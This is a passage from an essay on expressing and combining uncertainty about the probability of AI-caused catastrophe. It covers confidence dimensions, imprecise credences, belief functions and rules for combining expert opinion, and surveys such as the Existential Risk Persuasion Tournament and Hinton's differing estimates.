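Intelligence analysts and climate scientists often report how likely something is and, separately, how confident they are in that judgment. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) argue in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that this "confidence" covers three different things, each important for different reasons.

| Dimension of confidence | What it describes | How someone might express it about p(doom) |
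|---|---|---|
| Reliability of available evidence | How far the estimate comes from evidence about this case, as opposed to prior assumptions | "I'm mostly guessing." |
| Range of reasonable opinion | How widely sensible people's estimates could differ | "Anything from 10% to 90% is defensible." |
| Responsiveness to new information | How far the estimate is likely to move with the study that time and money allow | "Two more years of research would probably move me by 20 points." |

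The reliability of the evidence doesn't affect expected value, but it can matter ethically. Jurors in a criminal court, for example, need evidence against the particular defendant as well as a high probability of guilt. In 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was of course part of a weapons program, but that he could say so only with low confidence because analysts couldn't find the rest of the program. Bush, whose policy required an imminent threat, decided not to attack. The reactor was also years away from producing material for a weapon, so the United States could keep studying it. Israel destroyed it later that year.

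How far new information could move the estimate mattered more in the search for Osama bin Laden. In the fall of 2010, officials told President Barack Obama that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and Obama asked them to find out more. By the spring of 2011, they had run out of practical ways to do so. The leader of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was there at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. Obama ordered the raid although the evidence was still circumstantial and his advisers still disagreed, because waiting would reveal little more and would give bin Laden time to leave.

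Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people use these distinctions without instruction. They gave 223 national security officials three scenarios, including a raid to free hostages who might not be in the building, and varied the stated probability and each kind of confidence. All three kinds affected the officials' answers. Responsiveness affected willingness to delay twice as much as it affected any other answer. Even when further study was unlikely to change the analysts' view, disagreement among them raised the average willingness to delay from 4.3 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated their confidence in all three ways. They gave the same rating for all three only 17% of the time. The experiments used short, artificial descriptions, so they are better evidence that people can tell the three kinds of confidence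 apart than of how much each would matter in a real crisis.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses two scales to describe uncertainty. One ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. The other rates confidence by the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree, but it doesn't measure how much a finding might change with more research.

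US intelligence agencies follow a similar system under *Analytic Standards*, a directive that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015 and reapproved in June 2023. It defines "unlikely" as 20–45% and "very unlikely" as 5–20%, so a 10% chance of human extinction is "very unlikely," which illustrates Lewis's worry about replacing numbers with words. Confidence refers to the basis for a judgment, such as its sources and logic, and analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Where appropriate, they should also name the signs that would change their judgment, which gives readers some idea of how responsive it is to new evidence.

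Separating likelihood from confidence has not worked well in practice, according to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University (2024). The agencies disagreed about what confidence levels meant, the same facts about sources often determined both likelihood and confidence, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate." The paper's example of nonsense is a forecast that one country will "almost certainly" invade another, followed by a statement of low confidence. The options it considered were clearer guidance, a more rigorous definition, and replacing confidence levels altogether.

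Hayden's briefing on al-Kibar had almost exactly this form, and whether it made sense depends on what "confidence" means. He could have been nearly certain from background knowledge about Syria while having little direct evidence of a weapons program. But if low confidence meant that the judgment might well change, the statement would be incoherent, because someone who is 97% sure can give at most a 6% chance to later being 50% sure or less.

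A p(doom) range usually doesn't show how much the estimate would change with new information. Holden Karnofsky's 10–90% described the range of reasonable opinion, and Geoffrey Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate concerned the reliability of the evidence. Few people say how far they expect their number to move, by when, or what would move it. Karnofsky came closer in 2016, when he gave lower bounds with "moderate" and "high" robustness, though he didn't say what evidence might lower them.

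Suppose two researchers both put the risk at 30%, with a range of 10–60%. One expects experiments over the next two years to change her estimate, with a 60% chance that it falls to 10% and a 40% chance that it rises to 60%. The other thinks nobody will learn much until the dangerous systems exist. If the first researcher is right, a government has a good reason to delay those systems for two years while the experiments run. If the second is right, it would need some other reason, such as time to prepare for an accident.

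## Sets of probabilities and measures of ignorance

Two researchers who both put the risk at 30% may disagree about how far future research will move that figure. Someone with an imprecise credence, by contrast, has no single figure. She might think the evidence rules out 5% and 95% but gives her no reason to favor 20% over 70%, so only a set of probabilities can represent what she believes.

### A range without weights

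An imprecise credence has no mean because, unlike a second-order distribution, it puts no weights on the probabilities in it. The researcher who found a 1% risk and a 39% risk equally likely had a credence of 20%. Suppose a colleague also thinks the risk is either 1% or 39%, but can't say how likely each one is. Depending on the weights, the mean could be anything from 1% to 39%. A listener who averages his two numbers adds the assumption that he finds them equally likely.

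The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee. Each member has an exact probability for everything, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. If their probabilities of extinction range from 10% to 90%, she thinks extinction is more likely than drawing the ace of spades from a full deck, because every member does. She has no opinion on whether it is more likely than a coin landing heads, because the members disagree. When evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' rule. A finding four times as likely if extinction is coming as if it is not would raise the lowest probability from 10% to 31% and the highest from 90% to 97%.

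Having no opinion is different from thinking that two outcomes are equally likely. Suppose one person puts the chance that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe at exactly 50%, and another puts it at 45–65%. Slight evidence in favor of a pause would lead the first person to conclude that it would probably help. The same evidence might move the second person's range to 46–66%, which still includes 50%, so she would remain undecided.

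Imprecision can also arise from combining precise probabilities. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that a company will build superintelligence by 2040 and a 70% chance that nobody will know how to control it by then, but has no idea how the two are related. The chance of both could be as low as 30%, if they overlap as little as possible, or as high as 60%, if superintelligence arrives only in worlds where nobody can control it. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 42%, but that assumes the events are independent.

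The philosopher Isaac Levi insisted on distinguishing this state of belief from poor self-knowledge. A person may have a definite credence but find it hard to identify, as Paul Christiano's changing daily answers suggest he does. Thinking longer about their own opinion could help such a person find the number, but it would not help someone whose evidence doesn't support any particular number.

### Evidence too thin for a number

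The best-known case for imprecise credences comes from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose chances they know.

No exact probabilities fit both choices. If *r*, *b* and *y* are the probabilities of the three colors, preferring red to blue implies that *r* > *b*, but preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and therefore that *b* > *r*. An imprecise credence, in which the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, can fit both choices if people judge each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. Red (1/3) then beats blue (0), and "blue or yellow" (2/3) beats "red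 or yellow" (1/3).

These choices are evidence of how people decide, but they don't establish that people decide well. Some later experiments found the pattern less often than its reputation suggests. One explanation for the choices is that people have learned to distrust strangers who offer them bets, since the stranger may know what is in the urn. That caution would be sensible in a gamble, but it wouldn't justify similar caution about p(doom), because nobody set the risk from AI to win a bet.

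The philosopher James Joyce argues from evidence instead of choices. His premises are that a credence should reflect the evidence for it and that some evidence is too unspecific to support one number over nearby ones. He concludes that the proper response in such cases is "to refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all". Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects this conclusion but offers an example in its favor. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and more computing power would not change that.

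If a person with no information spreads her belief evenly over the possibilities, as defenders of exact credences could recommend, the result depends on how she describes them. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, uses this problem to argue that a single probability can't represent suspended judgment. Suppose all she knows is that ice crystals stay in a certain cloud for between one and two hours before falling out. If she spreads her belief evenly over times, there is a 50% chance that they stay for less than 90 minutes. She could equally well describe the process by the rate at which ice falls, which is inversely related to the time, and spreading her belief evenly over rates gives 67%. A set of probabilities can include both 50% and 67%.

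Resilience offers a better reply to Joyce. Someone with little evidence can give an exact credence and add that she expects it to change a lot. This doesn't justify preferring a bet on a familiar coin to a bet on one she has never seen, but anyone who thinks that preference is a mistake won't see this as a weakness.

Critics also object that a range replaces one arbitrary number with two. If 35% is unjustified, why is 10–90% better than 12–87%? Defenders answer that the ends of the range are vague, and that a rough range still commits a person to less than an exact number does. This is a good answer about belief, but it doesn't help when a decision depends on where the range ends. If a precaution is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds 11%, a range of 10–90% leaves the choice open and a range of 12–87% settles it.

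One could instead keep an exact credence and treat the doubt as uncertainty about which credence the evidence supports, like uncertainty about an ideal reasoner's answer. This again requires weights on the candidate credences, and a defender of imprecision will say that those weights are as arbitrary as the original number. She can admit that she would say 35% if forced to choose, but deny that this makes 35% her credence.

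### A fair coin and an unknown claim

The philosopher Roger White described a case in which imprecise credences behave oddly. A woman knows almost nothing about a claim, so her credence in it is 10–90%. A man who knows whether the claim is true writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. He paints over the coin's original markings so that she can't tell which side is heads. Then he tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up.

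Before the toss, her credence in heads was 50%. She now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so her credence in heads has to match her credence in the claim, which is 10–90%. It would have widened to the same range if the denial had landed facing up. Philosophers call this widening "dilation".

White's objection relies on the Reflection Principle, which is related to the rule that people can't rationally expect their credences to move in a particular direction. Under this principle, a woman who knows what credence she will rationally have after the toss should already have it. She knows that her credence in heads will be 10–90% whichever side comes up, so she should have that credence before the toss. This is absurd, because she knows that the coin is fair.

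The usual reply is to consider the committee members one at a time. A member who gives the claim 10% will put heads at 10% if the claim lands facing up and at 90% if the denial does. The two results are equally likely, so this member's average is 50%, as the no-drift rule requires. The same is true of every other member. The two results lead to different sets of opinions that cover the same range, so she can't know before the toss which set she will have. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that this reply does not rescue Joyce's account. On Topey's view, combining the account with the Reflection Principle can produce inconsistent beliefs, so its defenders must either find a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept that the rational credences in White's case are precise.

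Even if the beliefs are consistent, dilation can give someone a reason to avoid information. Suppose the woman can pay 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin landed heads, and that she judges bets by their lowest expected value. If she doesn't look at the coin, she will buy the ticket, for an expected gain of 10 cents. If she looks, the ticket's lowest expected value drops to 10 cents whichever side she sees, so she will refuse it. She would therefore pay up to 10 cents to avoid looking. Someone with an exact credence never has a reason to pay to avoid free information in a simple choice like this.

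The opposite problem arises when a range is so wide that no evidence can narrow it. If a person's credence in extinction covers everything from 0% to 100%, it will still do so after any finding that is possible whether or not extinction is coming. Bayes' rule leaves probabilities of 0% and 100% unchanged, and the updated values of the others still fill the space between. The statistician Peter Walley, a leading defender of imprecise probabilities, accepted this consequence for complete ignorance and recommended starting with a slightly narrower range for practical problems. A speaker who says "it could be anything" should therefore decide whether she means the full range. A finding 81 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming would move a range of 10–90% to 90–99.9% but leave a range of 0–100% unchanged.

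### Two bets that nobody should refuse together

Elga's argument against imprecise credences concerns action. A woman has a credence of 10–80% in some claim, such as rain tomorrow. She learns that she will be offered two bets on the claim, one immediately after the other, and can accept or refuse each. She cares only about money, and her opinion about the claim will not change between the bets.

| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
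|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Refusing both bets would be foolish, because accepting both guarantees $5. Nobody with an exact credence would refuse both, since Bet A is attractive at any credence below 60% and Bet B at any credence above 40%. But if her credence is 10–80%, each bet looks good to some members of the committee and bad to others. If rationality allows her to refuse any bet on which they disagree, she may refuse A and then B, giving up a guaranteed $5.

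Elga considers several ways to prevent this and rejects them all. The bettor could act on the midpoint of her range, 45%. She would then value a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true at exactly $45, and if her evidence can support such an exact price, there is little reason to deny that it supports an exact credence. She could narrow her range to fit what she has already done, so that refusing Bet A made her more confident of rain. But refusing a bet is not evidence about the weather. Or she could refuse A while planning to accept B. But she cares only about payoffs, and B's payoffs are the same as if nobody had offered her A, so her earlier refusal gives her no reason to accept B.

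In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that these arguments assume too much about how a rational person must handle a series of choices. They accept rules that allow her to refuse both bets. Chandler instead points to a rule for imprecise credences that forbids refusing both. Elga later conceded in an erratum that such a rule exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Bradley and Steele think it has counterintuitive results in other cases. She could also compare complete plans before the first bet. "Refuse both" is $5 worse than "accept both" at every probability in her range, so she can eliminate it immediately. This leaves open whether she has any reason to stick to a plan once she has made it.

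Perhaps the best reply is that the argument applies to choices, not to beliefs. People who can't rank two very different careers can also make a series of decisions that leaves them worse off than necessary, but few would conclude from this that every career must have an exact value.

The two bets still show what can go wrong when people use a range of probabilities to justify each decision separately. Suppose a government puts the risk from a new AI system at 10–90%. It approves the system, which makes sense only if the risk is below 20%, and then builds expensive shelters, which make sense only if the risk is above 50%. No single probability justifies both decisions, even though the range includes probabilities that would justify either one.

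The dispute matters in practice to people who try to benefit the distant future. Some philosophers argue that the long-term effects of most actions are so unclear that an impartial altruist has no reason to prefer one action to another. The argument depends on imprecise credences. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, dismisses it for that reason, citing Elga's paper in support.

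### When a range settles a decision

Some decisions don't require anybody to resolve this dispute. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would cause a loss *L*. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, doing nothing has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. The precaution is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *c*, or in other words *p* > *c*/*L*.

If *c*/*L* is 5%, the precaution is worthwhile at every probability from 10% to 90%, so someone with that range should take it and doesn't need a best guess. If *c*/*L* is 40%, the precaution is worthwhile at 90% but not at 10%, so the range alone doesn't settle the choice. Levi's rule permits any option that is best according to at least one probability in the set, if the person's other values don't rule it out, so she could take the precaution or decline it.

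People who want a definite answer have to add another rule. The best known is maximin, which picks the option whose worst expected result is least bad. With a loss of 100 units and a precaution that costs 40, the worst expected loss is 90 if she does nothing and 40 if she takes the precaution, so under maximin she should take it. The midpoint rule treats the risk as 50% and gives the same answer here, but the two rules can give different answers in other cases.

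| Cost of preventing a loss of 100 | Risk above which it is worthwhile | Answer from the 10–90% range alone | Maximin | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | Take the precaution | Take it | Take it |
| 40 | 40% | None | Take it | Take it |
| 70 | 70% | None | Take it | Do nothing |
| 95 | 95% | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Maximin is attractive when the worst result is extinction, but in this example it depends entirely on the upper end of the range. It treats 10–90% exactly like 89–90%, although the first range includes much lower probabilities of extinction. That would make the vaguest part of an imprecise credence the most important one. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed applying maximin only to probabilities that are reliable enough, but this requires deciding how reliable is enough.

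Maximin is also less reassuring when the precaution is itself dangerous. Suppose a pause in AI development would leave the risk somewhere between 5% and 95%, because less careful developers might continue in secret, while carrying on would leave it between 10% and 90%. Under maximin, carrying on is then the better choice, because its worst case is 90% rather than 95%. A slightly different guess about either worst case could reverse that result.

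All estimates in "the Leike Zone" of 10–90% call for the same decision about a precaution if its threshold, *c*/*L*, is below 10% or above 90%. Many decisions about AI safety plausibly have thresholds below 10%, because research and testing cost little compared with the loss of humanity's future. If the threshold is inside the range, the decision depends on whether the estimate is above or below it.

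How well a precaution works matters as much as its price. If a program costs 5 units and removes only a tenth of the risk, it prevents an expected loss of *p* × 10 instead of *p* × 100, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 50%, the middle of the Leike Zone. Someone who believes the risk is 90% should be willing to pay up to nine times as much to remove it as someone who believes it is 10%, even if both agree that they should act.

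A person can be in the Leike Zone with a precise credence. Someone at exactly 15% and someone at exactly 85% can both be in it and act alike. When the threshold for a decision lies outside the range, a speaker can leave open whether her credence is a single number, a distribution or a set of probabilities.

### Belief and plausibility

A set of probabilities doesn't show how strong the evidence is. The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed belief functions, which measure that strength directly. Ordinary probabilities for a claim and its denial must add up to one, but in a belief function the support for the two can add up to less than one, with the remainder representing ignorance.

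*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief published in May by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes using belief functions for existential risk. It introduces them with the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of the sides, one with a star and two blank. The problem is to estimate how likely the die is to land on a star.

She knows of only one star, so the evidence directly supports a star to degree 1/6, about 17%, which Lohn calls the belief in a star. She has also seen two blanks, so at most four sides can have stars, and the plausibility of a star is 4/6, about 67%. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a claim from 1. The gap of 3/6 is her ignorance about the unseen sides. If she has to give a single probability, she might assume that the unseen sides resemble the ones she has seen and say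 1/3.

Lohn gives a similar example in which a courtroom witness who is reliable 80% of the time accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony supports his guilt to degree 80%, but it doesn't support his innocence to degree 20%, because if she is unreliable, her testimony provides no information and Mustard may still be guilty.

For a catastrophe, Lohn writes the evidence as a triplet: the degree of certainty that the catastrophe will happen, the degree of certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The three numbers add up to one. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He converts a triplet into a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two:

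probability = certainty of catastrophe / (certainty of catastrophe + certainty of no catastrophe)

This formula gives 25% for both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. An expert with the first triplet has no ignorance, so belief, plausibility and probability are all 25%. An expert with the second has almost no evidence either way, so her belief in catastrophe is 0.1% but its plausibility is 99.7%. A policymaker who hears only "25%" from each expert would miss this difference.

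Groups that state different probabilities can also hold the same belief in catastrophe. Lohn shows that this could be true of two groups of forecasters, skeptics who estimated 0.1% and a concerned group who estimated 25%. Both could have a belief in catastrophe of 0.05% if the skeptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it. Lohn doesn't suggest that the forecasters thought this. Nobody asked them for triplets, and their stated reasons point to real differences about both kinds of evidence.

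### Turning ignorance back into a probability

Lohn's conversion formula is a weak point because it leaves out ignorance. It treats everything unknown as if it would divide in the same ratio as the evidence for and against a catastrophe. This is reasonable for a die if the three visible sides are a fair sample, but much less so for the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where a tiny amount of evidence determines the answer.

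The formula's 25% is about half of what the brief's own description of ignorance implies. A footnote describes ignorance as "effectively a uniform prior (i.e., 0.5)", and someone who starts at 50% and has almost no evidence should stay near 50%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives 0.001 + 0.498, or 49.9%. Combining the triplet with an explicit 50–50 prior by Dempster's rule of combination also gives almost exactly 50%.

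| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability if ignorance splits evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-seen die, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 16.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| No ignorance, [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Almost total ignorance, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| Some evidence for and none against, [0.2, 0, 0.8] | 20% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

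The last row shows a more serious failure, because an expert with modest evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance would have a p(doom) of 100%. Elsewhere in the brief, Lohn uses this triplet as one possible interpretation of an expert who is 20% certain of catastrophe. For complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer.

Splitting ignorance evenly avoids these results, but the probability then depends on how somebody lists the outcomes. If the list has three entries (extinction, some other existential catastrophe, and neither), two-thirds of the ignorance goes to existential catastrophe, and the expert with almost no evidence ends up at about 66%. The ice in the cloud had the same problem. A belief function can record how much a person doesn't know, but turning that ignorance into a probability requires a further assumption.

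### How two experts become 4.2% or 32%

Suppose one expert is 15% confident of catastrophe and another is 20% confident. To combine their opinions, we have to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% mean that the experts don't know or that they are confident no catastrophe will happen. Lohn shows that the combined estimate changes enormously depending on which interpretation we choose.

If the remainders are ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Both experts have some evidence for catastrophe and none against it. The combined evidence fails to support catastrophe only if neither expert's evidence supports it, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The combined belief is therefore 32%, and the plausibility is 100%.

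If the remainders are confidence that there will be no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the experts' numbers gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's number is for catastrophe and the other's is for no catastrophe. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so the belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Ronald Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the belief in catastrophe is 3% and its plausibility is 32%.

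An analyst may also think the experts are only partly reliable. If she gives each a reliability of 30%, she multiplies their certainties by 0.3 and assigns the other 70% to ignorance.

| What the experts' remaining 85% and 80% mean | Method | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Confidence in no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
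| Confidence in no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Confidence in no catastrophe, with experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Confidence in no catastrophe, with experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Confidence in no catastrophe, with experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Exact probabilities can produce a large gap too, because the combined answer depends on the experts' starting probabilities. If both started at 50% and gathered separate evidence, ordinary probability theory also gives 4.2%. If both started at 10%, it gives 28%.

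Both of Lohn's main results also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. This is rarely true for AI risk, where people read the same papers and discuss them with one another. The error from assuming independence grows quickly with the number of experts. Ten experts who are each 20% confident of a catastrophe would have a combined belief of 89% if the other 80% is ignorance, and of about one in a million if it is confidence that there will be no catastrophe. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a relative of the geometric mean of odds, which keeps the result within the range of the individual estimates.

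### When the evidence conflicts

Dempster's rule can give implausible results when experts disagree sharply. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, two doctors examine a patient. The first assigns 99% to meningitis and 1% to a brain tumor. The second assigns 99% to concussion and 1% to a brain tumor. Both consider a tumor very unlikely, but it is the only diagnosis that neither has ruled out. Dempster's rule discards the combinations in which the doctors' diagnoses conflict, which carry 99.99% of the total weight, and rescales the remainder, so the tumor ends up with 100%.

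Exact probabilities lead to the same conclusion if the doctors' evidence is independent and each is certain that the other's diagnosis is wrong. Doctors are seldom that certain. If each doctor moves one percentage point from their preferred diagnosis to the other doctor's, the combined support for a tumor falls from 100% to about 0.5%. Yager's rule treats the original numbers more cautiously, giving a tumor a belief of 0.01% and assigning the rest to ignorance. An analyst who combines the views of someone certain of doom and someone certain of safety could similarly end up favoring a third outcome that both consider remote, if the list of outcomes includes one.

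Lohn calls it an important shortcoming that the combination rules can produce paradoxes and widely different answers. He also accepts that experts may find it as hard to state the strength of their evidence as to state a probability. They may even state it less accurately, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities, though judging a source's reliability is sometimes easier than judging whether its claims are true. Their accuracy would be hard to check in any case. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) explains that imprecise probabilities, for example, have no strictly proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives people their best expected score only if they report their true opinion.

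His practical recommendation doesn't depend on the formulas. Policymakers should still ask experts for a probability, but they should also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would distinguish an expert who says 25% after studying a well-understood danger from one who says 25% but is mostly guessing. They would also show whether two experts at 15% and 20% are doubtful or reassured, which nobody can work out from the percentages alone.

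Lohn expects that the great ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and so encourage stronger policies. Plausibility alone would not justify those policies, because a claim can be highly plausible in this technical sense just because nobody has evidence against it. titotal's cosmologist, who has no idea whether somebody will shut down our universe, could report a belief of 0% and a plausibility of 100%. This describes his ignorance more honestly than a 1 in 230 chance, but it doesn't tell him whether to switch on the device, which would prevent a shutdown but has a 1 in 1,000 risk of destroying the universe. He should switch it on if he uses maximin and takes the plausibility as his worst case, but leave it off if he acts only on positive evidence of danger.

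## Allowing for disagreement and for one's own errors

An analyst can combine experts' estimates from outside, but the experts also hear one another's estimates and have to decide whether to revise their own. Suppose a researcher has an argument that the existential risk from AI is 95%. She thinks the argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 5%, so her overall estimate is 68%. Then she learns that most of the colleagues she respects have read the argument and still put the risk below 10%. She has learned nothing new about AI, but if their reaction raises her probability of a flaw to 60%, her estimate should fall to 41%.

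Philosophers call what she has learned higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether a person has reasoned well from the rest of her evidence. Lack of sleep and a financial interest in the answer can both be evidence of this kind. In the usual example of disagreement, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Both should now be less sure of their answers, including the one who got the sum right.

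A person's independent impression is what she would estimate from her own reasoning, ignoring what others think. Her all-things-considered estimate also allows for other people's views and for her own fallibility. She should use the all-things-considered estimate when betting, because it takes into account everything she knows. Someone collecting opinions may learn more from the independent impression.

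### Hinton's two numbers

In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, an organization that tests AI systems, Geoffrey Hinton said he thought the existential risk from AI was more than 50%. He said he did not give that figure "because there are other people who think it's less", and that 10–20% was a plausible figure that took account of "the opinions of everybody I know".

This is a large concession from one of the founders of the field. If Hinton were averaging his own 50% with 5% for everyone else, he would have to give his own view a weight of only 11–33% to get 10–20%. Averaging log-odds makes the concession look smaller, since equal weights would give 10–20% if everyone else were at about 1–6%. He described no calculation, so it is unclear which method is closer to what he did.

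People who quote Hinton often give only one of his two numbers. Axios gave only the 10–20% in its September 2026 article on the extinction debate. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives only "more than 50 percent". Both quotations are accurate, and the website correctly describes its figure as a personal estimate. But a reader of Axios would think Hinton considered humanity's survival very likely, while a reader of the website would think he did not expect humanity to survive.

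Hinton's later remarks make the smaller number harder to interpret. In July 2025 an interviewer asked whether he put the risk of catastrophe at about 20% in the next 20 years. He said "More or less, yes", and added that such numbers were "all just gut feelings", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). In a podcast interview after he won the Nobel Prize, he gave a different reason for 10–20%, saying that people are still the ones building these systems and that people are ingenious. If that is the main reason, the smaller number partly reflects his own view of the problem as well as a concession to his colleagues.

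### How far informed people disagree

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June through October 2022. As Hadshar describes it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another. The two groups' median probabilities of human extinction caused by AI were far apart, especially for early dates.

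| Extinction caused by AI by | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The ratio is smaller for later deadlines, which suggests that the two groups disagree partly about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) similarly reports that some skeptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

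People within each group disagreed even more. Among superforecasters who gave a probability above zero for 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest. Much of that ratio comes from very small probabilities, which people find hard to tell apart. When the organizers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, the median answer was 5%, but it was 1 in 30 million when they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. A difference between one in a million and one in a billion may therefore depend more on how someone answers than on what they believe.

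Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the tournament, then tried a smaller and more intensive format called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the skeptics' 0.12%. To move from the skeptics' figure to the concerned group's, a person would need evidence that is about 200 times more likely if the catastrophe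 is coming than if it is not.

Some of this gap depends on what counted as a catastrophe. The definition covered extinction, or at least a million years with either a population below one million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. It left out a future in which AI holds all the power but many people live comfortably. One participant later said that many of the skeptics thought AI would be enormously important but doubted that it would kill everyone. His own p(doom) was 20–30%, but he put literal extinction below 5%.

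The organizers had also picked people because they disagreed, so the 170-fold gap doesn't measure how far apart two randomly chosen experts would be. The project took place just after the release of GPT-4. In the institute's May and June 2026 survey, superforecasters' median probability that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2.4%, higher than in earlier rounds.

AI researchers as a group fall between the two camps. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked them for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. The median was 5%, the mean was 14.4%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median alone is a poor summary of these answers because it leaves out both the many researchers who see almost no risk and the minority who think such an outcome is more likely than not.

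In a newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9–26.4%. That interval shows how precisely the survey measured the panel's average, not how much the experts disagreed or how unsure each of them was. "Catastrophic" also meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of an existential catastrophe.

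The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. This can remove disagreements caused by misreading a definition, but the final answers are no longer independent impressions.

### When someone else's number should count

Suppose Anna puts the risk at 50% and Ben puts it at 5%. The argument that Anna should move toward Ben's view assumes that he is her peer, meaning that before she heard his number, she would have thought him as likely as herself to judge the question well. If so, she has no more reason to suspect a mistake in his reasoning than in her own. Concluding that he is the one who is wrong just because he disagrees with her would be circular.

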